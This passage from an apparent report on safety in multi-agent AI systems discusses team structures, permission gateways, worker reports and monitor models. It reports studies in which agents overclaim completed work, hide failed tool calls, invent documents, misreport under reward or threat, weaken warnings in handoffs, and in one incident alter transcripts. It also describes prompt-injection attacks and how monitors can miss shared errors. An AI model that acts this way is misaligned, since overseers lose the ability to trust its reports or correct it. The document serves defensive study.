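- **Review.** A coder could not finish until a reviewer approved its module. The reviewer was a dedicated agent, another coder or the manager.
- **Safety review.** The same three kinds of reviewer had instructions to judge the effect on the whole system.
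- **Shared responsibility.** Every coder was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and had to fix any safety issue it saw, in any module.
- **Escalation.** A coder that came across a safety concern had to report it to the manager, who decided what to do.
- **Safety lead.** The manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the finished system, with authority to change any file.
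- **Safety document.** Before dividing the task, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system and shared it with every coder.
- **Lead and document together.**

Only the last of these reliably brought teams into the range that single agents reached, both on average and in the worst runs. Some of those single agents had two extra sentences about safety in their instructions, so the remedy did more than mention safety. No form of review closed the gap, and neither did shared responsibility or escalation. The table gives the gain in safety score over the ordinary team, in percentage points, for the set-ups the researchers analysed most closely.

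| Model | Single agent | Group chat | Safety document | Safety lead | Lead and document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 54.2 | 53.5 | 78.9 | 84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 15.9 | 15.8 | 23.1 | 29.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | −2.8 | 7.3 | 37.6 | 36.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 15.9 | 19.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 10.5 | −0.6 | 10.9 |

With Sonnet 4.6, the team scored almost as well as the single agent, but this small gap doesn't mean the team was safe. Adding a lead and a document raised the team's score by another 19 points, so neither the team nor the single agent had been especially safe.

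Many organisations would try escalation first, but it might fail for two reasons. The rule applies only to a coder that has already found a problem, and in most of the ordinary team's runs no agent found one. The manager also couldn't edit files, so it had to pass any repair back to a coder. Shared responsibility removed this second obstacle by letting every coder fix any module, but it failed too. When eight agents have the same duty, each can leave it to the other seven. The safety lead could also fix any module, but it was the only agent with that duty.

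The document seems to work differently from the lead, since testing, discovery and fixing account for 76% of the lead's benefit but only 6% of the document's. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made coders more cautious within their own modules but no more likely to test the whole system. That would explain why the two remedies work better together.

### News and consulting

The second task was to write a program that recommends news articles. The agents had 359 articles, 46% of them labelled as misinformation, and the finished program had to choose 50 from another 90. The safety goal was to keep misinformation to at most 5% of the recommended articles, and the business goal was to get at least five million views.

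This time neither goal was achievable, even on its own. Only 45 of the 90 articles were genuine, so any full list of 50 contained at least 10% misinformation. The 50 most-viewed articles had about 4.3 million views in total, and 72% of them were misinformation.

Mythos Preview had the smallest gap here, at about 3 points, although it had the largest on the sepsis task. The other four models had gaps of between 12 and 17 points. Using the lead and document together again worked best, bringing teams to within a few points of single agents on every model except Opus 4.6, which still had a gap of 8 points. The lead alone added only 1.5 points on average.

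Diffusion of responsibility explains less of this result. Agents in the ordinary team discovered harm in only 7% of runs on average, and never with Mythos Preview, although that model had the smallest gap. Testing, discovery and fixing accounted for 16% of the gap, a share that was not statistically significant. The study doesn't identify what else made the teams' recommendations worse.

The third set of tasks was to write consulting proposals for ten clients. Some requests were harmless, such as managing waste at a car plant, while others involved predatory lending or evading sanctions. A language model scored each proposal's ethics from 1 to 7. With Opus 4.1, teams scored clearly below a single consultant. Adding an ethics lead from outside the chain of delegation raised the teams' scores above the single consultant's, and adding a safety document as well gave the best results.

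Opus 4.7 also showed a gap when the instructions put business first, of 0.81 points for a flat team of eleven and 0.95 for a team of twelve in which a partner delegated through four managers. The researchers lacked scores for 81 of the 150 single-agent runs in that comparison. Their two reanalyses of the data gave gaps ranging from 0.51 to 1.22 points, so the direction seems reliable but the size doesn't. The other three models showed smaller gaps.

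All five models came from Anthropic, every team consisted of copies of one model, and Claude models also did the annotation and scored the proposals. The study also treats the single agent's choice as the right one, a convenient standard but not an independent measure of safety. No program could meet all the goals of either software task at once, so the results are better evidence of how teams make trade-offs than of whether they keep an achievable limit.

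### Gaps and overlaps between controllers

Engineers faced these problems long before teams of AI agents existed. *Engineering a Safer World* draws on a suggestion by the French psychologist Jacques Leplat that accidents are most likely in boundary areas, where controllers manage neighbouring processes, and in overlap areas, where they control the same process.

At an iron and steel plant, a signal was supposed to show transport workers the state of the blast furnace. When it broke, it went unrepaired because the furnace and transport departments each waited for the other to fix it. The loss of a Milstar military satellite resembles the sepsis task even more closely. The launch vehicle's software used wrong values from a data tape, and investigators found that nobody had tested the software with the actual tape. Each group involved in testing had assumed another group was doing it.

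Overlapping authority can also cause accidents, because two controllers may give conflicting instructions. In 2002 two aircraft collided over southern Germany after one crew followed its onboard collision avoidance system and the other followed a ground controller whose advice conflicted with it. They would have avoided the collision if both had followed the same source. A safety lead that can edit any file has authority that overlaps with every coder's, so the team also needs a rule about whose change stands.

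The distance to a common superior also matters. In 1994 two American fighter jets shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. An Army base controlled the helicopters and an Air Force base controlled everything else in that airspace, and the two chains of command met only far above the level where the accident happened. Responsibilities were also confused within the Air Force's part of the structure. A surveillance officer thought she was responsible only for aircraft south of the 36th parallel, while the controller for the area to the north believed the officer was tracking aircraft there too.

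Basic STPA examines the control actions of one controller at a time, which makes such cases easy to miss. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) describes nine ways controllers can work together, such as sharing or transferring authority over an action, or joining and leaving a team during the work. It also extends STPA's third step from single unsafe control actions to unsafe combinations of control actions.

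When two controllers can each take two actions, each of the four actions is either taken or not, which gives 2⁴, or 16, combinations. The analyst checks whether each combination could lead to a hazard in some context. Eight more rows cover timing, such as one controller starting its action before the other has finished.

The sepsis team shows why this helps, even with a single action. If one coder doesn't test the complete program, there may be no harm, because another coder may test it. The danger is that all eight coders leave it out, and an analyst who considers each coder separately has no obvious place to record that. But the number of combinations grows quickly, from 256 for eight coders and one action to 65,536 with a second action. Kopeikin and colleagues developed an algorithm to keep the number manageable and automate part of the work.

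Kopeikin's 2024 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, presents the full method, STPA-Teaming. Analysts use it to look for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. Kopeikin applied it to piloted aircraft working with unpiloted ones and found causes of unsafe control that an earlier analysis of the same system had missed. Another thesis from the same department, Bishop's *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System*, used the method to identify flaws in coordination between aircraft as well as failures of individual components. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) applied a related extension, STPA-Coordination, to drone swarms.

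None of this work deals with language models, and Leveson supervised both theses, so there is little independent evidence for STPA-Teaming. Still, the method fits the problem well. Kopeikin and colleagues collected 101 interactions from the aerospace literature and found that those in systems not yet in service were more complex than those in systems already flying. Aviation has been slow to deploy the more complex arrangements, but software companies already let supervising agents assign and reassign work among agents during a task.

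### Narrowing permissions at each handover

A safety lead and a safety document both work through text that an agent reads, and Bellay and colleagues noted that an overloaded agent may lose an early instruction. This can happen when the software around the agent discards or condenses older text to make room. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *SemaClaw* that cutting the oldest text removes early constraints that still apply while keeping recent details that no longer matter. Summarizing the history is better, but the summary may omit or misstate a constraint. Nothing signals the error, and nobody can recover the constraint from the summary once the original is gone. A supervising agent can therefore lose a constraint before it assigns the task the constraint applies to.

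One way to preserve a safety constraint is to enforce it outside the model. SemaClaw, a framework for building personal agents, pauses the agent before high-risk operations until someone authorises them. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a broader system that limits how much authority one agent can pass to another. Its agents send every tool request through a gateway, a program that holds a signed record of what each agent may do. If an agent ignores an instruction to "always ask before deleting", the gateway can still block the deletion.

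An agent's authority, which Muruaga calls its scope, has four parts: the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D), and a list of actions it may not combine (X). When a supervising agent with scope 1 delegates to a worker whose role has scope 2, the worker's scope is

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

The worker gets only the permissions that both its own role and the supervising agent's scope allow, and it inherits the prohibitions of both. If the supervising agent may read, write and send email, and the worker's role covers reading, writing and deleting, the worker may only read and write. The gateway calculates these permissions, so neither agent can expand them. Budgets also pass down the chain, including limits on computing costs, irreversible actions and the number of handovers.

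Muruaga proves two results about this design. The first concerns an agent's blast radius, the set of resources it could still affect. Each resource r has a damage rating between 0 and 1, and an agent p has a damage budget β, part of which is already used:

BR(p) = R(p) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ β_max(p) − β_used(p)}

At each handover this set can shrink but can't grow. The worker can use only resources available to the agent above it. Its budget ceiling is no higher than that agent's, and everything that agent has already used counts against it, so the worker never has more budget left than the agent above. If an attacker takes over a worker three handovers down, the damage is limited to what that worker is allowed to do.

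The guarantee limits each worker's damage budget to what the agent above it has left, but it doesn't limit the combined total for workers under the same agent. If the supervising agent has 0.6 of its budget left and each of eight workers inherits that 0.6, every worker satisfies the theorem, but together they could use 4.8. This is the $800 problem again, and the gateway can keep the total within 0.6 only if it charges all eight workers to one account.

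The second result covers pairs of actions that are allowed individually but harmful in combination, such as reading a confidential document and then emailing an outsider. For every outcome the company wants to prevent, the list X must contain at least one pair of actions that the outcome requires. No sequence of permitted actions can then produce the outcome, because the gateway records the first action of the pair and refuses the second. This assumes that the list is complete, that it stays fixed during the session, and that the gateway handles requests one at a time. For plans with more steps, such as copying a document to a shared file and passing it on internally, the gateway can use ordered lists of three or more actions.

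Muruaga tested the design assuming that an attacker already controls the model. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, the test software inserted the attacker's command after the agent's first legitimate one. Attempts to send data or money out succeeded between 75% and 100% of the time without the gateway, depending on the setting, and never succeeded with it. The gateway also cut the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of attacks that tampered with things such as calendars and scheduled payments from 90.5% to 12.1%. In a separate set of 99 delegation scenarios, with chains of two to eight handovers, the gateway allowed or refused every request as predicted.

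With this protection, the share of user tasks that agents completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused everything that needed a person's approval, and by 8.6 points with simulated approvals. The protection also depends heavily on the completeness assumption. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, the full list stopped all 544 attempts to steal data, but removing a single pair let 39.9% of them through.

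### What permissions can't express

The gateway checks types of action, but many harms depend on the details. A worker allowed to make payments can pay the wrong person. InjecAgent also includes 510 attacks that do harm directly, without first stealing data, and 60.4% of these still succeeded because they needed only one action that was within the agent's scope. In 12 of the 18 AgentDojo attacks that got through, the attacker created a calendar event while the user's task called for the same type of action. The gateway's record also covers only one session, so an agent can read a document in one session and send it out in the next. Muruaga leaves the details of individual actions to other tools and tracking across sessions to future work.

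More basically, a permission can block an action but can't make one happen. The coders in the sepsis team could have stayed within their permissions and still produced a dangerous program, because the safety goal depended on somebody testing the whole program. Of STPA's four types of unsafe control action, a permission mainly addresses commands that a controller should not give, and it does nothing when no controller gives a command that is needed.

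A company can partly solve this problem by making release depend on whether the duty was carried out. For example, the gateway could refuse to release a program until it has a record of an agent running the complete version on real data. But it would still need a threshold for an acceptable result. In the sepsis task, a threshold of 95% would block every program that met the cost target, so a person would have to decide which goal to relax. Otherwise, the supervising agent would decide when it divides the work, perhaps without telling anybody.

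Narrow permissions also conflict with the remedy that worked best for Srinivasan and colleagues. If each coder can edit only its own module, an attacker who takes over one coder can do little damage, but a coder that notices a fault elsewhere can't fix it. A safety lead needs access to every file, which makes it the agent most worth attacking. One compromise is to let the lead read everything and run the complete program, but require approval for changes outside its own module. One agent would still be responsible for testing, but its repairs to other modules would have to wait for approval. Srinivasan and colleagues included no hostile agents in their teams, and Muruaga did not measure whether agents checked their combined work, so there is no evidence yet on how well the compromise would work.

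## What worker agents report to their supervisor

A supervising agent passes constraints to worker agents as task assignments, and the workers usually send back a short report. A worker may run hundreds of commands and abandon several attempts before it writes those few paragraphs. They are most of what the supervising agent learns about the task, so an error in them becomes an error in its process model.

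### A report in place of the work

*SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design for answering hard research questions from the web. A main agent splits the question into parts and writes a brief for each. A subagent receives only the brief, searches the web itself and returns a report. The main agent never sees the subagent's searches, the pages it opened or its reasoning.

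Subagents do not pass everything they read to the main agent, because it would crowd out the planning and comparison that only the main agent can do. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context, and finding a single fact may take many rounds of searching. On 200 questions from BrowseComp, a test of web research, the model DeepSeek V3.2 also scored higher with subagents and full instructions for using them (57.7) than in an ordinary set-up (47.7).

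If a subagent finds two sources that disagree and reports only one, the main agent has no sign that the other exists. Lan and colleagues partly address this by having subagents attach a link to every important conclusion. The main agent seems to use these links, since on the GAIA benchmark 26.4% of its tool calls opened a page and only 11.1% started a new search. Links help it check what the report includes, but they don't help it find what was left out. They are also less useful in software work, where a subagent often reports that a test passed, which no web page can confirm.

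A report can mislead in at least four ways. Suppose a worker at the appointment company has to correct the invoice totals:

- Omission: the worker notices that the customers in the test database look real, but leaves this out of its summary.
- Honest error: it reads the test results for the old version of the code and reports them as results for the new one.
- Unchecked success: it reports that the totals are now right without producing a single invoice.
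- Reward: it knows the fix fails for some addresses, but reports the task as complete because the supervising agent ranks workers by completed tasks.

These are hard to tell apart in practice, because a transcript can show that a report is wrong without showing why. The available studies measure mismatches between reports and transcripts well, but they are poor at identifying the motives behind them.

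### Warnings that lose their force

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to a warning after an agent correctly raises it. In the paper's simulated office tasks, a reviewing agent identified an unmet condition, such as a missing security approval for sending a document to a vendor. A model then wrote a handoff note, and another agent decided what to do based on the note, without seeing the full policy.

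When the note carried the condition unchanged, no agent took a forbidden action. After repeated compression, 97.2% of notes no longer presented the condition as binding, and agents took a forbidden action 31.9% of the time. Notes that left the condition for someone else to handle weakened it less often, in 76.7% of cases, but led to forbidden actions more often, in 60.8% of cases.

The warning sometimes remained. In one example, the agent still mentioned the missing approval in its note, but called it a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledged the gap and asked to send the document anyway. A supervising agent that only checked the note for a mention of approval would have found nothing wrong.

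Sun and colleagues repaired the notes by adding four facts: that the action must stop, what condition is unmet, who can resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. Adding all four reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. In a separate comparison, adding only the instruction to stop also brought forbidden actions to zero, while adding only the unmet condition reduced them from 81.2% to 73.4%.

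The researchers chose kinds of note that might weaken a warning, so these rates don't show how often notes weaken warnings in ordinary work. The notes also went to an agent that acted on them directly, but a supervising agent that decides on the next task from a worker's summary is in much the same position.

### Mistakes in ordinary reports

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) give the best figures for ordinary work in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They sampled 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and compared each claim with the record of what the agent had done. In 37.24% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence.

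The researchers separately collected 339 claims that agents admitted were inaccurate or unsupported after a developer challenged them. About 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. The rest look more like honest mistakes, although the researchers didn't try to establish intent. One agent added four to-do files to the existing six and reported a total of fourteen. Another reported that a fix was running and healthy in the live product, but the health check was for the previous version.

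People noticed these mistakes, and the mix of unnoticed mistakes may be different. The developer with the to-do list asked how the total had jumped from six to fourteen. A supervising agent handling eight reports at once might never ask, and would then base its next assignments on the wrong number.

### Success that nobody checked

When an agent claims success without checking it, it has often run a real check on something else. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent rebuilt a plugin that had been hanging at startup. It tested the plugin with a stand-in for the real program, and the test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent reported that the plugin should start normally, but when the developer tried it immediately afterward, it hung.

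*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) presents a benchmark to measure such claims. The researchers asked agents to review a set of files, for instance to audit a billing service for security problems, and to describe how they had scoped the review. The files all fitted within each model's context, and nothing in the prompts encouraged cheating. The researchers then checked the transcripts to see which files the agent had opened. They leniently counted a file as covered if the agent had seen one line that appeared nowhere else.

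In 67.9% of 1,140 runs across 12 models, agents missed at least one file entirely. The agent explicitly claimed to have read everything in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%, and disclosed it in only 19.6%.

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but anyone reading their reports would know to look again.

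Smyth and colleagues also ran a version in which six of the models were either required or forbidden to use subagents. Using subagents increased the share of runs that covered every file. But when a delegated review was still incomplete, the final report did not disclose this in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. One plausible reason is that the main agent had no information about the gap. Anthropic has acknowledged that its model Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

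The benchmark has only five scenarios, and the researchers made them demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates are therefore probably higher than they would be for everyday tasks.

Agents also report success when the task is impossible. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave 11 models tasks that depended on a file and disabled the tool for reading it. On average, agents answered without mentioning the failure in 62.5% of cases. When asked to download a document that did not exist, they invented one and passed it off as real in 45% of cases. GPT-5 never did so, and all these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures are of limited use now. Results from newer models in Smyth and colleagues' study suggest that the general problem remains.

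Reports of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other agents, nine of the builders' final reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion conflicted with the records. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a supervising agent should spend its limited checking time on claims of success.

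The evidence needed to check a worker's report usually exists. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares a report with the transcript behind it. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model caught 60% when given only a general request to find unfaithful claims. Both setups included the transcript, which is available to a monitor model but not to a supervising agent in a design like SearchSwarm.

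### Reports shaped by rewards

*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents misreport facts they know. It uses 1,532 tasks, each written in two versions. The neutral version states a routine job, and the other adds a reason to misreport: a threat, a reward, a lack of checking, or a conflict between goals. The versions are otherwise identical, and the agent has the true facts in both, so ignorance can't explain any difference in its reports. Another model judged whether the agent had misrepresented the facts, and it agreed with human judges 97% of the time on a sample of 100 cases.

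All nine models misreported more often when they had a reason to, by about 42 percentage points on average. On tasks that required using tools and reporting the results, GPT-5.6 Sol's misreporting rate rose from 2.2% to 36.8%. On long tasks with several progress reports, Grok 4.5's rate rose from 3.1% to 99.6%. A low rate under neutral conditions is therefore weak evidence that an agent will report accurately when it faces a deadline or a ranking.

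In the tool tasks, rewards produced the highest misreporting rates for eight of the nine models, and threats produced the lowest for seven. Xu and colleagues also tested combined pressures, but only on Claude Opus 5. Its misreporting rate fell from 58.7% with one incentive to 19.3% with all four kinds of pressure at once, mainly because it refused the task more often. This suggests that a mild incentive in an ordinary assignment may be more dangerous than obvious pressure.

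A lack of checking also raised the rate for every model in the tool tasks. This matters for any hierarchy built on condensed reports, because a supervising agent that reads only the report does no checking.

Rewards during training may have a similar effect. Smyth and colleagues suggest that if graders see only an agent's summary, training will favour agents that write convincing ones, and an agent that admits to a gap may score lower than one that hides it. OpenAI gave this explanation for false claims by an earlier model, o3, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in Smyth and colleagues' benchmark were still misleading. The benchmark can't show whether training was the cause.

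If an agent expects someone to compare its report with the transcript, it has a reason to alter the transcript too, as some agents did in the Hugging Face incident.

### A warning that passes through four layers

Suppose a larger company has two levels of supervising agents. A worker notices that the test database contains real people. For the safety team to hear of it, the worker must put it in its report, both supervising agents must pass it on, and so must the human reviewer. If each does so with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the warning arrives with probability

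0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66.

If each of four layers independently passes on 90% of warnings, about a third are lost along the way. To deliver 95%, each layer would have to pass on about 98.7%. Even the 90% figure may be too high, because in one of Sun and colleagues' comparisons, even a light summary weakened 25% of warnings. Four independent steps at that rate would deliver at most 32% of warnings intact.

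Repeated warnings help when their losses are independent. If three workers notice the problem and send warnings through separate chains, each with a 66% chance of arriving, the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − (1 − 0.66)³, or about 96%.

This changes when the layers share a blind spot. Suppose the company's policy describes everything in the test database as invented, so every layer dismisses warnings that some of the data is real. If those warnings make up 10% of the total and all others get through, each layer would still pass on 90% when tested alone on the full set. The whole chain also delivers 90%, because the later layers pass on everything the worker reports. But the missing 10% are always the same warnings, so three such chains deliver no more of them than one. A test that counts delivered warnings would therefore favour this chain over one with independent losses, even though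 this chain can never report real data in the test database.

Agents built on the same model are likely to share some blind spots. SearchSwarm's subagents use the same model as its main agent, and the agents in each of Srinivasan and colleagues' teams also shared a model. Xu and colleagues found that related models, such as Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, responded similarly to the different reasons for misreporting. This is only indirect evidence of shared blind spots, since two models can fail at the same rate on different cases.

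The arithmetic also assumes that a warning exists from the start and that each layer either forwards it or drops it. Some warnings emerge only when somebody compares several reports. Liu tested this in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), using small puzzle worlds whose rules the agents had to work out. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In another, eight agents each played one round and left the next agent a note of at most 300 characters.

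All six models learned less in a chain, where each player passed a 300-character note to the next, than as a single agent. After eight rounds, the chain had learned about as much as the single agent had after four. Most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries rather than from the length limit, since 300 characters were enough to state the rules of every world. When Liu let each writer read the full record of all earlier rounds, but still gave the next player only 300 characters, this recovered 70% to 82% of the difference in the worlds with the largest losses. Telling the writers to record their evidence, or to list what was confirmed and what was still open, changed little.

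Liu's agents worked in sequence rather than in layers, but a supervising agent that condenses its workers' summaries is also summarising summaries. If three workers each mention one odd-looking customer name, the supervising agent may drop each mention as trivial, and then nobody above it can see the pattern. Liu's result suggests that each layer should write its summary from the original records, but reading those records is the work that condensed reports were meant to save.

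### When the explanation arrives with the work

A human reviewer often gets the work itself as well as a report on it, but the report can influence how the reviewer judges the work. Carlucci and colleagues call this rationale-anchored review. A coding agent submits its changes together with its explanation of them. The reviewer reads the explanation before or alongside the code, and then tends to confirm that the code does what the agent said instead of working out independently what it does. Carlucci and colleagues argue that more time would not solve this, because a careful reviewer also starts from the agent's account.

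In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent's report could have misled a reviewer. A developer wanted a list of saved sessions to leave out those on the main branch of the code. The agent reported that a function now filtered those sessions out, and the recorded tests passed. A reviewer who looked for the filter would have found it. But under one condition, an earlier line ended the search before it had collected the sessions to exclude, so the filter did nothing. The agent's explanation would have directed the reviewer's attention to the filter and away from that line.

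Carlucci and colleagues had no data on how severe this is in practice, as with their other findings. If it is serious, the reviewer could counter it by reading the code and writing down what it appears to do before opening the explanation. The explanation is still necessary, because code shows what a program does but not always what the agent meant it to do. A mismatch between what the code does and what the agent meant is useful feedback, and the reviewer is more likely to notice it after forming a separate view.

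Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* that supervising agents can also give a report more or less weight depending on who appears to have sent it.

### Fixing the fields in advance

Restricting what reports can contain can make them safer. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to defend against prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides instructions in text an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. In an ordinary agent, that text stays in the context and can influence every later decision.

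In AgentSys, the main agent must define the fields it needs before it sees any result. If it needs a list of colleagues, it might specify a name and an email address for each, both as text. A worker then reads the raw material in its own context and fills in those fields. The main agent accepts the answer only if it is in the correct data format. If the worker can't complete the task, it returns one of a fixed set of error messages. The format has no separate field for passing a hidden instruction, such as one to forward the company's bank details, to the main agent.

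On AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks that Muruaga also used, attacks succeeded 30.66% of the time against an undefended agent and 0.78% of the time against AgentSys. Agents also completed slightly more ordinary tasks with AgentSys, 64.36% instead of 63.54%, perhaps because the main agent had less clutter to read. These figures are for GPT-4o mini, an old model, and the full system also includes a validator that checks risky tool calls and a sanitizer that removes suspicious text. With only the separate contexts and restricted answers, attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time, but agents completed only 56.10% of ordinary tasks.

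Wen and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this protection. A text field can hold any text, so an attacker may be able to put an instruction where a name should be. Numeric and yes-or-no fields are much safer.

The same restriction keeps out warnings. Suppose the supervising agent at the appointment company asks for the cause of the invoice fault, the file to change and whether the tests pass. The worker can fill in all three correctly and still have nowhere to write that the customers look real. An error message wouldn't help, because the task didn't fail. The supervising agent chose the fields using its existing process model, so it is least likely to have provided a field for warnings that the model is wrong.

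Strict answer formats may also make agents less willing to report known failures. An agent that must choose between A, B, C and D will often pick one even if it could not open the file it needed. Guo and colleagues took three of the models that had concealed failures most often and removed the requirement to answer in a set format, such as multiple choice. The share of cases with a concealed failure fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for one model, from 95% to 72.5% for another, and from 87.5% to 52.5% for the third.

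A partial solution is to add a required field for concerns, with a short list of permitted values such as "none", "data may be real" and "stop: approval missing". A fixed list limits what an attacker can send through the field, and it could still carry the instruction to stop that mattered most in Sun and colleagues' repairs. However, it would cover only problems that somebody had anticipated. Adding "other" would at least let the worker tell the supervising agent that it had seen something unexpected and that somebody should open the transcript.

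## Monitor models as a second source of feedback

A monitor model acts as a sensor that reads a worker agent's transcript directly, whether or not the worker's report gives anyone a reason to open it. If a worker at the appointment company reports that the invoice totals are now correct, the monitor can check whether any command in the transcript produced an invoice.

As a sensor, the monitor is only partly independent of the agent. The software around an agent records its commands and their results, but the agent writes the reasoning in between. *MALT* (2025), a collection of labelled transcripts from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggests when this matters. METR tested monitors with and without access to the agents' reasoning. The reasoning made little difference for detecting reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task,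 because the cheating appears in the code. It was essential for detecting sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately performs below its ability, because often nothing in the output reveals it, so the monitor relies heavily on text that the agent wrote.

### From a transcript to an alarm

OpenAI described one working system in March 2026. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking read the transcripts of the company's own coding agents, including their tool use and reasoning. It looked for behaviour that conflicted with the user's intent or company rules, and sent suspicious cases to people. It read each session only after the session ended, so it could report harm but not prevent it.

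Many monitors produce a score instead of a verdict. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), the monitor scored each transcript from 0 to 1 on how likely it was to need review. Some of the agents had a secret side task in addition to their main task, and the monitor saw only the instructions for the main task. METR then set the alarm threshold using innocent runs, in which the agent had no side task. With 1,000 innocent runs, for example, a threshold just below the fiftieth-highest score would set off an alarm on 50 of them, or 5%.

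The 5% false alarm rate holds only for work that resembles the innocent runs. The six main tasks take a person between two minutes and four hours. A company whose agents do other work could get a very different rate from the same threshold, so it needs its own innocent transcripts to set one.

Large monitoring systems have several stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists four automated layers before the human response: activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it produces text, and a probe is a small program that looks for a pattern in them. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it using little enough compute to run in real time. Probes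 depend less than the other three sensors on what the agent writes about itself.

Monitoring in stages saves money if a cheap check covers everything and expensive checks cover only what the cheap one flags. But later stages never check what an earlier one let through. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold for flagging, and the later stages have to remove the false alarms that result.

According to Goryachev, Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for severe incidents in 2026 and found three. It then scanned about 481 million, flagged about 9.2 million (1.9%), and found one more incident in a second pass over the flagged transcripts. Some of the other flagged transcripts may have contained lesser problems rather than being false alarms.

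If the original 141,000 had been a random sample, three incidents would imply roughly 10,000 in the larger set. Either Anthropic targeted its first search well or the broader scan missed many incidents, and the totals alone are not enough to tell which.

### Rare violations and common alarms

Suppose agents take 100,000 actions, 100 of which break a rule. A monitor catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of innocent actions. It raises 95 true alarms and misses five violations, but it also flags 999 of the 99,900 innocent actions. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are real.

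The monitor is accurate by most standards, and the problem is that violations are rare. If 10,000 of the 100,000 actions broke a rule, the same monitor would raise 9,500 true alarms and 900 false ones. The monitor could therefore be useful to one company and a nuisance to another, even though the vendor quotes both the same two error rates.

Someone has to separate the true alarms from the false ones, and a second monitor could do part of that work. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first, and the company acts only when both monitors flag an action. If their errors are independent, the second monitor confirms about 90 of the 95 true alarms (95%) and about 10 of the 999 false ones (1%). About nine in ten of the confirmed alarms are then true, but the company misses about five more violations.

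If the second monitor makes exactly the same errors as the first, it confirms all 95 true alarms and all 999 false ones, so the company pays for it but gains no information.

| Arrangement | True alarms | False alarms | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 95 | 999 | 5 |
| Both must flag; independent errors | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Both must flag; the second repeats a tenth of the false alarms | 90 | 100 | 10 |
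| Both must flag; identical errors | 95 | 999 | 5 |
| Either may flag; independent errors | Almost 100 | 1,988 | Fewer than 1 |

Even a small overlap in the monitors' errors adds many false alarms. If their errors are independent, the second monitor repeats one in a hundred of the first's false alarms. If it repeats one in ten, there are ten times as many false alarms, and fewer than half of all alarms are real. The last arrangement suits a company that must not miss a violation, but it nearly doubles the false alarms.

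### Where shared errors come from

Monitors that run on the same model, or on models from the same developer, may share errors. OpenAI seems to have taken this into account. In the discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a commenter from OpenAI explained that several different monitors read each transcript and that some run on older models. The older models probably have different weaknesses from the newest one, but they come from the same company and may have been trained on much of the same data.

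Using different models doesn't remove errors that come from the instructions. In the invoice scenario, a second monitor from another developer would have read the same outdated policy as the first. It probably would have raised no alarm either, and the agreement between the two would have looked like confirmation.

Monitors can also share their evidence. If a transcript is incomplete or wrong, every monitor that reads it is affected by the same omissions or errors. A useful second sensor therefore observes something different, as well as running on a different model. A probe, for example, uses activations instead of text. A query that counts the real customers in the test database doesn't depend on any agent's record, so it is closer to Leveson's dotted line than a second monitor reading the same transcript would be.

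A company can measure how much two monitors' errors overlap before relying on the second monitor. Suppose each monitor flags 100 of the same 10,000 innocent transcripts. If their errors were independent, they would both flag about one. If they both flag 40, requiring both flags removes only 60% of the first monitor's false alarms, instead of 99%. The company also has to run this test on violations, since two monitors may have different false alarms and still miss the same kind of harm.

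### AI auditors on labelled transcripts

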